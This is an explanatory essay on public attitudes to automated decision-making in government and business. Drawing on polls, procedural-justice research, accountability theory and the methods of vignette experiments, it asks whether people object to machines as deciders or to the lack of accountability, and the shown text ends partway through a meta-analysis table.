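# Do people object to AI authority because it is not human or because it is not accountable?

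## What do people object to when a machine decides about them?

Public agencies, courts, banks and employers use computer programs to help decide who gets bail, a benefit, a loan or a job. In some cases an official reads the program's output before deciding, while in others the output is the decision. In polls, most people say they want a human in charge. Researchers in law, psychology and political science have tried to find out why, because people could have different reasons, and those reasons call for different remedies.

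Two American polls from 2026 found broad support for human involvement, but they leave open much of what people object to when a machine decides about them. In September the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that large majorities in both parties want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. About eight in ten adults called this "extremely" or "very" important. A few months earlier, researchers at Johns Hopkins University had asked 2,122 adults about a legal right to deal with a real person. *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (The Independent, 2026) reported that 73% wanted that right in government settings, 74% in education and essential services, 76% in legal proceedings, and 79% both in medical and mental health care and in cases where an AI "decides against you".

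"Human control" can mean many things here. The Associated Press interviewed some people about the AP-NORC results for a story that Fortune carried, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). A truck driver in Minnesota feared that self-driving trucks would take his job, and he mentioned the film *Terminator*. A teacher in Utah complained that the president was letting AI companies do whatever they want. Neither was talking about a machine that decides somebody's bail or benefits. The Johns Hopkins question comes closer, but a person could say yes to it because humans catch mistakes, because you can argue with a human, because being judged by a machine is degrading, or just because automated phone lines are frustrating.

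### A refused claim and three objections

Suppose a woman loses her job and claims a welfare payment. A week later she gets a letter refusing it on the ground that her income is over the limit. A program made the decision from her payroll and bank records, and no official looked at the file. Her old employer had just paid her several weeks of overdue wages at once, and the program counted that sum as regular monthly income. The letter does not mention the wages. It gives a phone number, but the person who answers can only read the decision off a screen and cannot change it.

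She may raise an outcome objection, which concerns the results she expects from the decision-maker, whether errors, bias or simply a loss to herself. For example, she may object that the decision is wrong and that the program will make the same mistake with others. She may raise a procedural objection, that nobody asked her about the wages, the letter gave no usable reason, the phone call achieved nothing and no one has to answer for any of it. Or she may raise an agent objection, that a machine has no business settling whether a person can pay the rent. She would hold this even if the program had taken her account into consideration and calculated correctly.

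One way to sort her complaints is to imagine a human clerk in the program's place, with everything else unchanged. The clerk makes the same error, sends the same letter and lists the same useless phone number. She is still out of money and still unheard, so most of her complaints still apply. Only a complaint that disappears with the swap was about the machine as such. But people who imagine a clerk also tend to imagine that he would have noticed the wages, so experiments need some care to prevent this.

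Pollsters sometimes try to rule out one reason for objecting to AI by asking people to assume it doesn't apply. For Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers asked 1,397 adults to suppose it were proven that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a human. Even so, 81% wanted to rely on both together, 14% on a human alone and 3% on the AI alone. Choosing both doesn't necessarily show an objection to the machine itself, since someone who cares only about accuracy could think two readers miss less than one. The 14% are better evidence of that objection because they chose the reader they had just heard was worse, though some of them may not have believed the premise.

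### Deciding and advising

Reading a scan is also a different job from refusing a benefit. Authority here means the power to make decisions that bind others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates theoretical authorities, whose judgements give people a reason to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives give them a reason to act. A doctor's diagnosis is an example of theoretical authority, while a speed limit is an example of practical authority. Most theorists think a speed limit binds because of who issued it, regardless of its content.

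The benefits office's refusal in the example changes what the claimant can collect until somebody overturns it, even if it is wrong or she is not persuaded that her income is too high. A program that only recommends a refusal to an official gives advice rather than exercising authority. In practice the difference can be slight, since an official who approves every recommendation unread has in effect handed the authority to the program.

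People object more to AI making decisions than to AI assisting with them. Researchers at Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 US adults in July and August 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI decide unsupervised who gets a job, a loan or a college place, who leaves prison on parole, or which patient goes first for a medical procedure. More would let it assist (34% in hiring, 26% in parole). In the Quinnipiac poll, 80% said they would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules.

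Binding power can't be the whole story, though. Between 45% and 54% of the Rutgers respondents did not want AI used in those five decisions at all, which rules out advice as well. (The Rutgers sample came from an online panel that was not randomly drawn. The researchers weighted it to match the population, so the exact percentages deserve less trust than the gap between assisting and deciding.)

### What people want from a procedure

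The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began the study of objections to procedure in the 1970s, decades before anyone polled the public about AI. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, describes how they asked American students to imagine various conflicts and ways of settling them, described without words like "lawyer" and "judge". A strong majority thought the fairest method was one where an advocate argues for each side and a neutral third party decides. Thibaut and Walker explained this by distinguishing process control, which is control over the chance to present evidence and arguments, from decision control, which is control over the final result. Under the students' favourite method the parties give up decision control but keep process control, whereas the welfare claimant had neither.

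Gerald Leventhal proposed a longer list in 1980. Tyler (1988), in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, sets out its six criteria, and they are worth holding against the program:

- consistency, or similar treatment across people and over time
- the ability to suppress bias and favouritism
- the accuracy or quality of the decisions
- correctability, meaning opportunities to put right an unfair or inaccurate decision
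- representation, meaning that the people affected have a part in the process
- ethicality, or agreement with general standards of fairness and morality

A program could do very well on consistency. The one in the example fails on correctability and representation because of how the agency set it up. Accuracy is listed as a procedural criterion, but it concerns results. Someone who rates a machine's procedure as unfair may mean that it gets things wrong, so we can't tell from a fairness rating alone whether they object to the procedure or the outcome.

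Tyler tested these criteria in a spring 1984 telephone survey of 1,575 Chicago residents, looking at the 652 who had had substantial dealings with the police or the courts in the previous year. Their views of how fair the procedure was strongly influenced their satisfaction and their opinion of the authorities. Seven things separately affected how fair they thought it was: the authorities' effort to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, the chance to state one's case, the quality of the decision, the chance to have errors corrected, and the absence of bias.

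What people say in interviews may not match what they do, so evidence from behaviour is useful. MacCoun reports a study of civil litigants in federal courts in nine states who had gone through arbitration and could accept or reject the award. Their choice was more strongly associated with how fair they found the procedure (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). In New Jersey, officials introduced arbitration hearings for car accident claims to relieve the courts, and private settlements fell from 92% to 45% of cases as people took the hearing instead. The motive litigants cited most often was to "tell my side of the story".

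Governments have a practical interest in this. Tyler and Mentovich's *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (2023) argues that threats of punishment work only while somebody is watching, whereas people who regard an authority as legitimate obey it voluntarily. Fair procedure helps build that belief by giving people a say, treating them neutrally and with respect, and giving them reason to trust the authority's motives. A meta-analysis of 64 studies, whose abstract appears in *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness* (2018), found significant correlations between procedural justice, legitimacy and compliance with the law, though the results varied widely between studies. These correlations don't establish that fair treatment makes people comply, because people who obey the law anyway may think better of the police.

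Almost all of this research concerned human authorities. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, pick out voice and justification as the parts of the theory that bear most on machines. Voice can matter because it may change the result and because it acknowledges the speaker as a member of the community whose view counts. If the claimant wants to change the result, a program that takes in her explanation about the wages and recalculates gives her that. If she wants acknowledgement, it is much less clear that a program can give it. If it can't, her complaint ("nobody listened to me") would sound procedural but would be an agent objection, because no redesign of the program would cure it.

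Whether people experience it that way is an empirical question. Chen and colleagues point to studies in which people treat computers by social rules they know do not apply, for instance by rating a computer more gently when that same computer asks for the rating. The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato speculated in 1977 that law might look more impartial to ordinary people if computers replaced judges, who have their own prejudices and class position. He made an exception for computers that someone had programmed to be biased, and worries about algorithmic bias have made that exception a large one.

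### Legitimacy, accountability and contestability

A procedure can feel fair without being fair. This makes MacCoun uneasy about his own field's findings, because an authority can easily offer courtesy and a chance to speak, and use them to keep people content with unjust results. For example, an agency could give the welfare claimant a sympathetic hearing, thank her, and refuse her again because of the same wrong figure.

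The word "legitimacy" is split in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber considered a regime legitimate when its people believe in its authority and in the need to obey its commands. Most political philosophers use the word to mean that an authority really has the right to rule. Polls and experiments can measure only people's belief, or perceived legitimacy.

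Philosophers disagree about what the actual right requires, and their answers look a little like the claimant's own list. For Joseph Raz, an authority is normally justified if following its directives helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than deciding for themselves would, so accuracy matters a lot. Consent theorists hold that nobody, however accurate, may impose duties on another person without that person's agreement.

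Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability more narrowly than everyday use does, as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct, another can pose questions and pass judgement, and the first may face consequences. The account giver here would be the benefits agency, and the account holder might be a court, an auditor or a parliamentary committee. Publishing the program's code would not be enough, because transparency, which Bovens treats as a precondition of accountability, does not by itself oblige anyone in particular to examine the agency's conduct. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, but the account holder need not impose them. Ombudsmen in many countries, for example, cannot formally punish anybody but can still be very effective in getting people redress.

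This definition doesn't require the account giver to have made the decision personally. An agency can answer for its program much as it answers for its clerks. Someone who insists that the decision-maker itself must explain the decision and suffer for its errors is asking for more than Bovens does, and probably more than a program can provide.

Contestability is the affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. The idea comes from Leventhal's correctability, and it can exist without accountability, just as accountability can exist without it. The claimant might get her money after an appeal without anyone ever explaining why the program misread the wages. Or auditors might censure the agency for a thousand such errors without reopening her case. Talking to a human, as the claimant did by phone, guarantees neither contestability nor accountability, even though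 the Johns Hopkins respondents wanted a right to do so and some laws provide one in some form.

### Why the reason matters

If the objections are mostly procedural, agencies can address them by redesigning the process while keeping the program. They can ask claimants about odd payments before refusing them, state the figure that decided the case, and allow an appeal to someone with the power to reverse the decision. In this example, those changes would also have caught the error, so perceived and actual fairness would have improved together. MacCoun's warning suggests that agencies can't count on this. To address objections to outcomes, agencies need better results and evidence of them that people believe, although a claimant who is rightly refused may still object to her loss.

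No machine can meet an agent objection. If a claimant believes that only a human being may decide whether she gets a payment, making the program more accurate or adding a hearing and an appeal won't satisfy her. The agency has to give the decision to a person or overrule her objection. An agency that mistakes an agent objection for a procedural one will pay for hearings that don't reconcile anyone to the decision. If it mistakes a procedural objection for an agent one, it will add a person to the process and change nothing else, and the claimant will again be talking to someone who can only read her what is on the screen.

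## How can an experiment tell an objection to the machine from an objection to the procedure?

A researcher can rewrite the welfare claimant's story so that a clerk, instead of a program, refuses her, and then randomly assign people to read one version or the other. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, trust in government and everything else, so a difference between their answers should come from the text. This is called a vignette experiment because people respond to a vignette, or short invented case. If they rate how fair the decision was, the human-AI fairness gap is the average rating for the clerk's decision minus the average for the program's.

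Most researchers vary several details at once. In a factorial design, they vary each detail independently. For example, they might vary whether the decider is a human or a machine, whether the person affected gets a hearing, and whether that person gets reasons, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, wrote cases about government decisions ranging from which potholes to fix to who leaves prison on parole. They varied the kind of decision, the data behind it, the share of decisions that were wrong (10% to 50%) and, for machine decisions, the oversight. Each of their 599 respondents rated 30 cases, with either a human making the decisions in all of them or a computer program making the decisions in all of them.

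In a conjoint experiment, respondents usually see two profiles side by side and pick one. The profiles might describe two benefits offices that differ at random in who decides, how often the decisions are wrong, how long a claim takes and whether claimants can appeal. From thousands of choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature changes an office's chance of being chosen, averaged over the other features. Because respondents have to trade features against each other, the results also indicate whether people who prefer a human decider would give that up for a lower error rate.

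### What readers fill in

Random assignment ensures that the two texts caused the difference in ratings, but readers may still have taken the texts to differ in more than one respect. Someone who reads that "an algorithm refused the claim" may picture a form letter, no appeal, a crude rule that misses unusual cases and nobody to blame. "An official refused the claim" may bring to mind a person with a supervisor. These are sensible guesses, since many real systems work that way, but they can make an objection to the procedure or the outcome look like an objection to the agent.

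Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, set out the condition that an experiment has to meet. Information equivalence holds when changing one detail of a vignette does not change what readers assume about the other details. They expected it to fail often, because readers use what they know about the world to infer other details from the ones they are given. For example, democracies are more often in Europe than dictatorships are, so a reader who is told that a country is a democracy should think it more likely to be European.

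To check, they surveyed 3,080 Americans in 2015 about using force against an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers then asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, covering ten background features such as its region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States. They asked about the past so that people would not treat these features as results of democracy. In the simplest version of the vignette, the two groups gave different answers on all ten. People told that the country was a democracy pictured it as richer, whiter, more Christian and friendlier to the United States.

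In an experiment about machines, the researcher could ask participants whether the claimant can appeal, how often the decider gets things wrong and who would be in trouble for a mistake. These questions are placebo tests, because the answers should not differ between versions of the vignette if the researcher changed only what they meant to change. Dafoe and his co-authors found any awareness that a vignette might change more than intended in only 14% of the published scenario experiments they reviewed.

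They tried three remedies. Telling readers that the situation was general, and not about any country in the news, did not help.

When the vignette gave the country's alliances and trade, the groups' beliefs about these moved closer together, as did their beliefs about the related facts of joint military exercises and investment, though a difference almost always remained. The groups' beliefs still differed widely on religion, wealth and region, which the vignette left out. A text that states everything becomes tiring and eventually unbelievable. Stating one fact can also widen the difference in beliefs about another. If the vignette places the country in the Middle East, readers infer even more about its religion from the word "democracy" than they did before.

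The same limit applies to research on machines. Chen and colleagues told participants in their robot judge experiments that the human and the algorithm both predicted risk "to a very high degree of accuracy", but participants still thought the algorithm was less accurate.

The third remedy was to build an accident into the story, which Dafoe and colleagues call an embedded natural experiment. An officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president dies and the army takes over, while in the other the president and the democracy survive. Because luck decides the outcome, readers have little reason to picture two different kinds of country. This remedy worked best, even for facts that the more detailed vignette had stated. However, believable accidents are hard to invent, the result applies only to countries like the one in the story, and the accident can stir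 feelings such as sympathy for a wounded leader.

The experiment could tell readers that the benefits office has a backlog and draws lots to send half the claims to clerks and half to a program, under the same rules and with the same right of appeal. Readers would then have no reason to suppose that the program gets simpler claims or that only a careless office would use one. They might still think that a program overlooks things a clerk would notice. Explaining how a claim reached the program would not remove that belief, which is about what programs do.

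Unequal assumptions make a result doubtful, but not necessarily wrong. In the nuclear weapons study, every version of the vignette led to the same broad conclusion, that people are less willing to attack a democracy.

### An invented example

A made-up example shows how much an assumption can matter. Suppose readers rate a clerk's refusal of a claim 0.8 points fairer than a program's on a 7-point scale. The text does not mention appeals, but when asked, 80% of those who read about the clerk assume that the claimant can appeal, against 30% of those who read about the program. If believing that an appeal is possible adds 0.6 points to the rating, whoever decided, then the difference in assumptions accounts for 0.3 of the 0.8 points.

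The share of people who make the assumption differs by 50 percentage points between the two groups. Making it changes a person's response by 0.6 points, so the assumption accounts for 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 points of the 0.80-point gap and leaves 0.50 points unexplained.

The researcher could check this by telling everyone that the claimant can appeal. This would be news to 20% of the clerk's readers and 70% of the program's readers, so the clerk's average would rise by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 points and the program's by 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 points. The gap would shrink by 0.30 points, as predicted.

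The remaining 0.50 still includes the effects of every other assumption that differs between the groups, such as those about errors, hearings and who gets the blame. No experimenter can be sure of having listed all of these assumptions, so it would be a mistake to call the 0.50 an agent objection.

An agency that plans to announce only that a program now decides claims should expect the full 0.80, because the public will make the same assumptions as the readers did. Someone asking how much people object to the machine itself should start from 0.50 and try to lower it.

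Economists similarly distinguish aversion based on beliefs about ability from aversion to the choice of a machine in itself. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had people evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had produced them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. Because they could see the answers, they could judge the quality instead of guessing at it. But an answer to an economics question has no power over anybody, so the result applies more to machines as advisers than as authorities.

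### Offsetting a gap and explaining it

If a right of appeal makes people rate a machine's decision as fairer, that doesn't show they objected to the machine because it offered no appeal, since an appeal might improve the rating of a human's decision just as much. The table gives two invented patterns, in which every reader is told plainly whether there is an appeal.

| | Human decides | Machine decides | Gap |
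|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal benefit:** no appeal | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| **Equal benefit:** appeal | 5.4 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| **Larger benefit for the machine:** no appeal | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| **Larger benefit for the machine:** appeal | 5.4 | 5.3 | 0.1 |

Where the benefit is equal, the appeal adds 0.6 points to both ratings and the gap stays at 0.5. An agency could still use the appeal to win acceptance for the machine, an effect called algorithmic offsetting, because a machine with an appeal (4.9) scores slightly above a human without one (4.8). But the missing appeal does not explain the gap, because people who know that both procedures have an appeal still prefer the human by 0.5 points.

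Where the machine benefits more, the appeal adds 0.6 points to the human's rating and 1.0 to the machine's, and most of the gap disappears. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Its size here is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. In the form researchers use to estimate it,

rating = 4.8 − 0.5M + 0.6A + 0.4(M × A),

where M is 1 if a machine decides and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if there is an appeal and 0 otherwise. The last term counts only when a machine decides and there is an appeal. In the equal pattern its coefficient is zero.

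Experiments differ on whether improving the procedure helps machines more than humans. In the larger of their robot judge experiments, Chen and colleagues found that a hearing helped human and machine judges about equally, with no sign of an interaction. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, gave 4,250 people in Germany three cases about refugees, daycare places and university admission. Reasons specific to the individual's case raised ratings of automated decisions more than ratings of human ones, which narrowed the gap between them.

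Chen's group told its comparison readers that there was no hearing, whereas Henning and Langenbach told theirs only the outcome, so their readers could assume that a human official had looked at the person's case and that a machine had not. If they did, giving reasons would narrow the gap, as mentioning the appeal did in the invented example, even if reasons are worth exactly as much from a human as from a machine. An unequal benefit is therefore easier to interpret when comparison readers are told that the safeguard is absent than when they are told nothing about it.

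Interactions are also hard to detect. After a first experiment with 1,710 people was inconclusive, Chen's group calculated that they would need about 5,000 for an 80% chance of finding an interaction between the hearing and the decider. A small study that finds no interaction may just have had too few participants to detect one.

### Why mediation analysis needs strong assumptions

Researchers can't state every fact in a vignette, so many ask readers afterwards what they believed and estimate how much of the gap in ratings those beliefs explain. This is called mediation analysis, and the belief is called the mediator. As in the invented example, they calculate this by multiplying the effect of the decider on the belief by the effect of the belief on the rating.

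The example took the second of these effects, 0.6 points, as given. A researcher has to estimate it by comparing readers who believe there is an appeal with readers who don't, and those groups were not randomly assigned. People who trust the government may be more likely both to assume an appeal and to rate any official decision as fair. Part of the 0.6 would then reflect trust in the government. If the true effect of an appeal were 0.2, the assumption of an appeal would account for 0.10 points of the gap instead of 0.30. The influence could also run the other way, if readers who dislike the refusal conclude that the claimant cannot appeal.

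Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, proved that the estimate is sound under an assumption they call sequential ignorability. Roughly, among people who read the same version and have the same measured characteristics, who holds the belief must be as good as random. This can't be tested directly, even when the vignettes are randomly assigned, so they recommend a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how much the result would change if the assumption were false to various degrees. Chen's group used mediation analysis to look for the sources of the gap they found. They adjusted for each reader's trust in legal authorities, but acknowledge that the assumption they still needed is strong and unverifiable.

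Another method is to compare an experiment that doesn't mention an appeal with one that says whether there is one, and to attribute the drop in the gap between human and machine to readers' assumptions. This works in the table's equal pattern but fails where an appeal helps the machine more than the human. If, as before, 80% of readers assume an appeal for the human and 30% assume one for the machine, the gap is 0.68 when the text is silent. Granting everyone an appeal cuts it to 0.1, a drop of 0.58, while ruling appeals out cuts it to 0.5, a drop of only 0.18. Neither drop matches the effect of the difference in assumptions, which accounts for 0.30 points if measured by how much an appeal helps the human and 0.50 if measured by how much it helps the machine.

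Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, show that such a drop generally mixes the effect of the assumption with the interaction. They suggest having a separate group read the same profiles and guess the missing fact without rating the profiles, so that asking about the assumption can't change the ratings. When they tried this on choices between candidates for mayor, much of the effect of a candidate's race came from what voters inferred about the candidate's party, while the effect of political experience was mostly direct. The method still relies on the usual mediation assumptions, but it measures what readers infer. Researchers could use it to learn what people assume about a benefits office once they know that a program makes the decisions.

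### One case alone or two side by side

Whether people compare a human's decision with a machine's also matters. In separate evaluation, each person judges only one of the two. In joint evaluation, each person sees both, as in the Quinnipiac question about medical scans.

Separate ratings and forced choices can give very different results even when the opinions are the same. If every reader would give the human 5.1 points and the machine 5.0, separate ratings would show a trivial gap of 0.1, but in a forced choice all of them would pick the human. A choice shows which option people prefer but reveals little about how strongly they prefer it.

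Seeing both options can also change people's opinions. A machine's 4% error rate is much easier to judge beside a human's 7%, so a side-by-side comparison can help a machine that performs better. It can also hurt the machine by showing people that the question is about humans and machines, which encourages them to give the answer that seems respectable.

*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments using joint evaluation, in which 841 people chose between human and algorithmic helpers in financial and romantic matters. The helpers differed in how much control they left to the user and in how good their results were. Both features affected people's choices, and the researchers found limited evidence that people reject algorithms by default. They also criticise some earlier studies for giving less information about the algorithm's expertise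 or accuracy than about the human's, which favours the human. However, their participants were deciding whether to hand over a choice of their own, an option the welfare claimant did not have.

None of this makes one method right. Separate ratings come closer to the position of someone who gets a single letter from a single office. Joint choices suit a voter or a legislator who has to decide which system the office should use. (Both concern imagined cases, and people may react differently to a real refusal.)

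### Crossing who decides with who answers

The experiment that most directly tests whether people object to the machine or to the lack of accountability varies, independently, who makes the decision and whether anyone has to answer for it. For the benefits office, this takes four versions of the story. Either a clerk or a program refuses the claim, and either the head of the office must explain the refusal to an independent tribunal or the text says that nobody has to explain it to anyone. The tribunal can question the head, judge her conduct and penalise the office.

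The head of the office should answer for both the clerk's decision and the program's. If the clerk answered for himself and a manager answered for the program, the versions would differ in who answers as well as in who decides. Bovens's definition of accountability allows one person to answer for both decisions.

If people object only to the lack of accountability, they will rate the clerk and the program the same, and will rate both higher when the head of the office answers for them than when nobody does. If they object only to the machine, they will rate the program lower than the clerk, and accountability will make no difference to either score. They may well object to both. The two factors could also interact. Accountability might matter more for the program than for the clerk because nobody can blame a machine, or less because readers doubt that the head of the office could explain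 what the program did.

Even in a crossed design, readers may make other assumptions, so the text would still have to state the error rate and the right of appeal, and the researcher would have to ask what readers believed about them. Some readers may also doubt that a clerk answers to nobody. If they assume he has a supervisor, the program will look worse by comparison.

An experiment can mislead badly if it mentions oversight for machine decisions but not for human ones. Waldman and Martin's respondents rated the legitimacy of each decision from −100 to 100. Machine decisions averaged 8.94 when a professional oversaw them and −26.39 when there was neither oversight nor notice to citizens. Human decisions averaged −8.72, but the human cases never mentioned oversight. Machine decisions therefore rate about 18 points higher or about 18 points lower than human ones, depending on which machine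 condition is used. These figures don't show whether oversight would have raised the ratings of human decisions as much.

Other researchers have varied parts of the design. In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) crossed three kinds of account giver with three kinds of account holder, but AI had supported every decision in their study. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, a Dutch survey experiment with 2,483 people, compared human with algorithmic discrimination. However, it measured how much responsibility people assigned to the public body, not whether they found a decision more acceptable when told who would answer for it.

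## How large is the preference for human decision-makers when little else is said?

Most researchers have run simpler experiments than the crossed one, telling participants little more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. The results can't establish why people object, but they show how strongly people prefer human decision-makers. The strength of that preference varies a great deal with the decision, the wording of the question and the people who answer it.

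### Choosing between a person and an algorithm

Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, asked nationally representative samples in six countries to choose between a human and an algorithm for ten decisions, most of which involved a serious risk. Some people got no further information. Others read a brief account of the human's expertise, the data behind the algorithm, or both.

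In every country, a strong majority preferred the human. Describing the human's expertise increased that majority by only 3 percentage points, probably because people had already assumed the human was competent. Describing the algorithm's data reduced it by 11 points, so people seem to have assumed the algorithm was based on less data. Describing both reduced it by 8 points, the sum of the two separate effects, so a brief description of the data helped the algorithm about as much whether or not people had also read about the human's expertise.

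Kaiser and colleagues conclude that information alone has a fairly modest effect on whether people accept algorithms. Of the other factors they measured, prior experience with algorithms was most closely linked to people's choices. Among people with good experiences, the preference for the human reversed once they read about the algorithm's data. This doesn't prove that good experiences make people more accepting of algorithms, since people who already like algorithms may use them more and remember using them more favorably.

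In preliminary findings from an earlier paper by two of the same authors, *Do People Like Algorithms?* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2023), people who knew nothing about either decider split about equally between the human and the algorithm. A brief account of the algorithm's data again moved people towards the algorithm, this time by a large amount. The starting points may differ because the 2023 scenarios covered diverse settings, whereas the later ones concentrated on serious risks, but the two studies also asked different people.

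Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* describes an online survey in which about 4,000 people picked algorithms far more often than commentary on the subject would suggest. In everyday scenarios, they chose mostly on cost, mistakes and speed. They leaned towards a human when the stakes rose, and they tended to stick with whichever option the survey gave them first. That tendency is a reason for caution about other studies, because a human is usually already doing the job, and some of the preference for humans may just be a preference for leaving things as they are.

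### Ratings of particular decisions

Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022), in *Humans versus machines*, surveyed a random sample of the German population in July 2021. Each of the 3,930 respondents rated four short cases, about a bank, an employer, early release from prison and an employment agency. In one version of each case, a program decides automatically. In another, the program recommends a decision to an employee, who has the final say. In the third, the employee weighs the information and decides, and a program only supplies data.

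Respondents rated the fairness of the arrangement on a four-point scale from "not at all fair" to "very fair", and they chose the lower two answers more often than the upper two. On average, they rated the fully automatic version as the least fair and the other two about the same. Ratings also varied a lot by type of decision. The job and prison cases got lower ratings than the bank and employment agency cases, and drew the strongest objections to removing the human. In the bank cases, respondents rated a recommendation followed by a human decision as fairer than a decision made mainly by the employee.

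Kern and colleagues suspect that people want a human more when more is at stake, but they did not measure how serious respondents thought each decision was. They did vary whether the decision would help or penalise someone. Respondents thought it fairer to use these systems to hire people or offer them support than to dismiss them or cut their benefits, while in banking, whether the decision helped or penalised someone made no difference. Respondents were judging the whole arrangement, including the versions where the employee decides, so the result doesn't show that people object more to a machine deciding when the decision is a penalty.

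Even readers of the employee's version first read that the organisation had developed a computer program, so nobody rated an official working without one. The study therefore measures how people react to taking the decision away from a human, rather than to introducing a computer.

Some respondents were harsher than others across all four cases, and these differences made up about half of the variation that the details of the cases did not explain. The effect of who decided also varied between people, though age and gender explained little of that variation. An average gap can therefore come from a minority who object strongly while many others hardly care.

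Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, asked 2,100 people in Hungary about trust rather than fairness. One group read about medical diagnoses, hiring, transport and financial investments with human involvement, and the other read about the same decisions with automated AI support. People trusted the human versions more in every area except investment. The difference was smaller among people who understood AI well, worried little about privacy or had an open personality. Investment may be an exception because people see it as calculation, or because it is the only one of the four areas where a machine's mistake can lose people money without affecting their health, safety or job.

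Unlike the decisions above, a budget binds a whole population. In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich (2021) had 572 Germans read about how the European Union divides up its annual budget. In one version politicians decide, as they do now. In another an AI system decides alone, and in the third the AI suggests a budget and the politicians pass it. All readers saw the same pie chart of spending. The table shows how far ratings for the two AI arrangements fell below those for politicians alone, on scales from 1 to 5.

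| | AI decides alone | AI suggests, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens have a say | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| The process is fair and appropriate | −0.35 | no clear difference |
| The budget will achieve its goals | −0.22 | no clear difference |
| Acceptance of the decision | −0.35 | no clear difference |

Starke and Lünich conclude that people tend to see an AI that decides alone as illegitimate. "Illegitimate" is a strong word for gaps of half a point or less, which are small by the usual standards of psychology. Respondents also rated the politicians in the comparison poorly, giving them only 1.90 out of 5 for letting citizens have a say. The respondents were volunteers, and nearly 60% had higher education, so the figures may not hold for Germans in general.

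Readers filled in details here too. They saw the same pie chart but expected the AI to be worse at achieving the budget's goals, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Even when they read that the AI alone made the decision, they rated politicians' part in it at 2.63 out of 5, compared with 4.45 when politicians decided by themselves. Many evidently did not picture an AI acting entirely on its own, and the gaps might have been larger if they had.

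People are less negative about algorithms when they are asked about reasons a government might use them, without being asked to compare them with humans. Magistro and her co-authors used a sample of 17,000 people in 16 OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies, and found that 55.6% supported a majority of the reasons listed. Someone could accept most of those reasons and still choose the human in a survey like Kaiser's.

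### Aversion and appreciation

Researchers often call the preference for humans "algorithm aversion". *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes it as preferring human forecasters or decision-makers even though algorithms generally do better. The paper also describes "softer" forms, in which people prefer humans in the abstract, without clear evidence about who performs better. Nearly all the results so far show this softer preference. It would be unfair to call it irrational, because someone who knows nothing about a program's record has no obvious reason to pick it over an experienced official.

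The term "algorithm aversion" became popular through a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, subtitled "People erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". MIT's *How we really judge AI* summarizes the paper's finding as that people are less forgiving of an AI's errors than of a human's. The paper was therefore about people losing confidence in a machine after watching it fail, which is different from objecting to machines from the start.

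Four years later, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite pattern. In six experiments, ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The two papers' findings are compatible, although the papers gave their names to opposing positions. People could start out trusting an algorithm's advice more than a person's, then lose that trust faster when the algorithm makes mistakes. Participants in both papers were deciding whose forecasts or estimates to rely on, so none of them were under a machine's authority.

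### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Two teams published meta-analyses in 2025, pooling a large number of experiments to see when people prefer which. To compare studies that use different scales, they convert each result into Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers:

d = (average for the AI − average for the human) / standard deviation.

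A negative d means that people favoured the human. A d of −0.2 is conventionally small and one of −0.8 is large.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants. The average in its online results file, *Descriptive Statistics*, is d = −0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to −0.14. With a difference of this size, a randomly chosen person who judged a human would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who judged an AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference.

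The spread of the effects matters more than their average. In a new experiment of this kind, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.20, a very strong preference for the human, to 0.78, a strong preference for the AI. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them favour the AI. The table lists some conditions that went with stronger and weaker preferences.

| Condition | Average d | Number of results |
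|---|---|---|
| AI has extensive autonomy | −0.28 | 351 |
| AI has limited autonomy | −0.05 | 86 |
| Legal matters and public safety | −0.45 | 28 |
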